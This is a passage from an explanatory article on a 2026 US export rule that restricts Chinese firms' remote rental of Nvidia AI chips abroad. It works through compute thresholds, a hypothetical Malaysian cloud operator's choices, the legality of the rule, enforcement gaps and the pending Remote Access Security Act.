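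The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance stands to benefit most, since TikTok and its other apps depend on them, and online retailers such as Alibaba also use them. But these companies also develop language models, and they can use the same chips for both.

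### Converting 12 million TPP into chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with 757 H100s without a licence, but not 758.

For Blackwell chips the limit depends on the model. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 whether one uses its 8-bit or its 4-bit speed. The B300 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would give it a TPP of 40,000. But Nvidia made it much faster on 4-bit numbers, at up to 15,000 trillion operations a second:

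15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The export rules take the highest value a chip can reach, so the limit for B300s is closer to 200 than to 300.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| B300, by 8-bit speed | about 40,000 | about 300 |
| B300, by 4-bit speed | up to 60,000 | about 200 |

ByteDance's known rentals far exceed this threshold. Its 2,304 B200s in Norway total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, and the 36,000 planned for Malaysia would total 108 times the threshold.

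Renting 757 H100s at $2.65 per chip per hour costs about $17.6 million a year, which many start-ups could afford. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. H800s calculate about as fast as H100s, so 757 H100s could repeat that training run in about five months. But at 40% of full speed, they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule's control on models began.

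A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. That would work well for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the model, but badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train more of their models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Beijing had planned roughly the reverse. It set aside its limited H200 imports for training and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips.

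### A Malaysian operator's decision

Suppose a Malaysian GPU cloud has 10,000 H100s at one site and was already renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI laboratory when the rule took effect. The rented chips total 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold, so the company needs a licence by February 17.

On the figures from the CoreWeave section, each chip costs $19,190 a year, including the cost of capital, and is rented out for 7,884 hours. At $2.65 an hour, the company makes a profit of about $17 million a year, and the laboratory pays it about $42 million. If the laboratory left, the company might have to rent out the chips it had used at the short-term price of $2 an hour.

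| Decision | Company's yearly result |
| --- | --- |
| Get a licence and keep the laboratory | $17 million profit |
| Cut the laboratory to 757 chips and rent out the other 1,243 at $2 | $11 million profit |
| Drop the laboratory and rent out all 2,000 at $2 | $7 million profit |
| Cut the laboratory to 757 chips and leave the others idle | $9 million loss |
| Drop the laboratory and leave all 2,000 idle | $25 million loss |

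The company should apply for a licence but start looking for other customers straight away. Finding them matters more than the exact price. Reducing the laboratory's share to 757 chips looks attractive in the table, but the laboratory might have no use for such a small cluster and take all its business elsewhere.

Dividing the 2,000 chips among three unconnected sites would put each site below the threshold. If the company did this only to avoid needing a licence, BIS could treat it as evasion, which the export regulations forbid.

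The company could also carry on without a licence. Under the rule, operators who do this will "face future export restrictions". This could put a GPU cloud out of business if it needs to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. If suppliers also stopped sending spare parts, the company's other 8,000 chips would be at risk too. The threat matters less to a company that plans to run its old chips until they stop earning money and then close.

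The contract may also cause problems. If the laboratory paid in advance, the company may have to return money it has already spent on chips. If the laboratory signed a take-or-pay contract, the two sides may argue over whether the laboratory still has to pay for computing power that the company can no longer legally provide. A bank that lent against the contract would want to know whether those payments are still owed before lending more.

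### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

The second part of the rule applies even to GPU clouds with no Chinese customers. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also removed the Diffusion Rule and restored older licence requirements for countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

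*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis's study of the trade behind this decision, found that China recorded 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reported shipping there. China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by their first destination, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because the category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server. That average rose sharply in 2026.

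The licence requirement for the five countries doesn't apply to chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian GPU cloud therefore needs a licence to install 5,000 B300s in Johor, even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals, while CoreWeave or Microsoft could install the same chips there without one. Nscale, which is British, and Nebius, which is Dutch, are also at a disadvantage there.

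During a chip shortage, a few months' wait for a licence can decide who gets a contract, because Nvidia has other customers ready to take the chips. A Malaysian company that wants computing power quickly now has a reason to rent from an American operator. Local operators could try to work with one, for instance by providing the building and electricity while the American company owns the chips, but they would then earn rent instead of income from selling computing power.

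The exclusion doesn't help American companies serve Chinese customers. If CoreWeave opened a site in Johor and rented 2,000 H100s there to a Chinese laboratory, it would need a licence just as a Malaysian company would.

It also assumes that American buyers are less likely to let chips be diverted, which is questionable. Nanos and co-authors think more diverted chips are reexported from the United States than from anywhere else.

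 It is a belief about hidden trade and therefore hard to check, but the Supermicro indictment also concerns servers assembled in America.

A third part of the rule deals with chip design. Factories such as TSMC's must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless its designer can show otherwise. The rule gives designers in countries subject to a licence requirement fewer ways to show this, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made through a design firm in Singapore.

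### Why data centres in the United States are outside the rule

The rule requires a licence only for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia does none of these when it brings a chip from Taiwan to Virginia and sells it to a GPU cloud there, and neither does the GPU cloud when it later rents the chip to ByteDance. The rule therefore doesn't require a licence for the sale or the rental, even though it refers to data centres "wherever located", which seems to include Virginia.

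Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can even build their own data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule may therefore move some Chinese customers to American sites. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that about 13% of China's remote access already came from the United States, which leaves about 1 million H100-equivalents elsewhere. Providing that much computing power in the United States with Blackwell chips would take about 800 megawatts, nearly half of what CoreWeave was running in September. Few American sites have that much power to spare, and operators may hesitate to sign a long contract that Congress could soon make illegal.

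### The first weeks

The rule affected the market before its first deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. The rule lets some shipments already in transit on November 19 arrive by December 21, but it makes no such exception for orders still in a factory.

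Banks put loans for related projects on hold. Malaysia is particularly exposed, because international banks had lent heavily there to landlords whose buildings depend on Chinese tenants. A bank can't easily judge such a loan until it knows whether the tenant's supplier will get a licence.

SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. For comparison, renting out a million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each would bring in about $17.5 billion a year. The $12.58 billion probably includes multi-year contracts, so it may be a fairly small part of what Chinese companies rent. Some of the delayed business could resume once BIS starts issuing licences.

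Owners are trying to sell chips they can no longer use as planned. By November 25, sellers were offering thousands of B300s, CNBC reported (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge in offers directly to the rule. Two other people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centres with Chinese customers.

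The rule also covers transfers within the five countries, so an owner in Malaysia needs a licence to sell to another Malaysian company but not to an American one. Data centres in Asia have also been offering spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices have dipped.

The dip is unlikely to do much harm to GPU clouds elsewhere. Even if Chinese companies gave up all the computing power they rent outside the United States, they would free only about 1 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of what GPU clouds were expected to add in 2026. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on November 17 that she still expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. Nvidia can send the chips it can't ship to Malaysia to CoreWeave or Microsoft instead.

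If the rule ended nearly all rentals outside the United States, the US lead would lengthen by a little less than the four months estimated earlier for all Chinese rentals. Small rentals, exempt recommendation systems and any licences that BIS grants would reduce the effect.

### Responses in Asia

China has threatened countermeasures. It can't restore its companies' access to rented chips by itself, so it would have to put pressure on the United States in another area. The obvious option is to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China announced sweeping new controls on them in October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries. Both governments suspended their measures the following month. The American suspension runs until January 10, 2027, about five weeks before existing operators need their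 licences under the remote access rule, so the two governments could easily end up negotiating over the subsidiary and remote access rules together.

China could also retaliate by refusing more American chips, but it already keeps most H200s out. Its AI companies would also be the first to suffer, because Huawei can't quickly replace the chips they rent.

South-East Asian governments want both American chips and Chinese tenants, and the rule makes it hard to have both. Malaysia has said it will warn data centres about companies on the Entity List. In July 2025, it had already begun requiring permits to export or re-ship high-performance American AI chips. These permits can help stop smuggling, but they don't cover rentals, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

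The US government has told other countries that if they tolerate evasion, it may restrict their exports to the United States, require more licences for chips, lower their status in the export control system, or put individual companies on the Entity List. These threats matter in Malaysia, where much of the data centre industry depends on Nvidia. But a host government gains little from searching its data centres for Chinese customers whose business was legal until November, and if it felt unfairly treated, it could cooperate less with American inspectors.

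### Whether the rule is lawful

Opponents of the rule can point to BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 and to its officials' more recent doubts about their powers. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend those powers, which suggests that many members thought BIS needed the extension.

The government can answer that it is regulating chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, and BIS has long restricted sales according to how the buyer will use the goods. Requiring a licence to send new chips to a data centre that serves a Chinese laboratory fits this pattern well, since it resembles requiring one to send machine tools to a factory that makes missiles.

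The argument is weaker for existing rentals. A Malaysian company that bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since isn't exporting, moving or changing the use of anything. That may be why BIS threatens such companies with restrictions on future shipments instead of declaring the rentals illegal. BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable" and advises companies to consider raising their concerns during the comment period.

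A court may never decide whether BIS exceeded its powers. The government relied on the 2018 act to issue the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The act also exempts export controls from most of the law companies normally use to challenge regulations. A foreign GPU cloud could still sue on the ground that BIS exceeded its powers, but BIS also decides whether that company gets its next chips.

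### What BIS can check

BIS can see large, openly declared rentals fairly easily. Nscale knows that Spring (SG) belongs to ByteDance, and the contract states how many chips Spring rents. An operator with a stock market listing or international lenders also has a lot to lose by lying. For companies like these, the threat of losing future chips may be enough to make them comply.

Customers who hide behind a reseller are much harder to find. The rule covers indirect access, so these rentals need a licence, but the operator has to discover the real user first. A laboratory could also spread its work over many operators and stay below the threshold at each, and nobody would see the total unless BIS collected customer lists from all of them.

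The exemption for recommender systems is another weak point. ByteDance could rent 5,000 chips to recommend videos and use some of them at night to train a language model. An operator that rents out bare machines probably wouldn't notice. BIS could ask customers to certify what they run, which would make a false statement punishable, but the penalty would be difficult to enforce against a company in China.

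The rule could also encourage smuggling. Until November, owners of chips in Malaysian data centres could legally rent them to Chinese customers, so they had little reason to send the chips to China. Some owners now want to sell quickly, and Chinese buyers pay very high prices. Dealers in Shenzhen were still offering B300 servers in late November, according to Stan, and one said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Transfers now require a licence, which makes such sales illegal earlier in the chain but won't stop sellers who are prepared to break the law.

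US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described the rule as a way to "close off indirect access" through both smuggling and remote access. Efforts to stop the two can conflict in the short term, because officials have to monitor both the chips that leave data centres and the customers who still use those centres.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle some of the legal doubts by passing the Remote Access Security Act. It would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, even if no chip was exported or transferred.

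Power over remote access would make the biggest difference inside the United States, where everything is subject to the export regulations, even if it never leaves the country. With that power, BIS could stop a ByteDance office in Beijing from renting Blackwells in Virginia. BIS could also write simpler rules for existing rentals abroad, because the rules wouldn't depend on when the operator had bought the chips or whether it had changed their use.

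The act wouldn't ban any rentals by itself. BIS would still have to decide which customers, chips and amounts to control, and the act wouldn't make it easier for operators to find out who was using their machines. American GPU clouds could lose more business than under the present rule, which doesn't restrict their domestic business with Chinese customers.

Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It still wasn't law in early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the measures they expected next. The November rule may have made the bill less urgent by covering most foreign rentals. The rule has also given senators who want to go further a specific gap to close, since the United States is now the easiest place for a Chinese company to rent many Nvidia chips without a licence.
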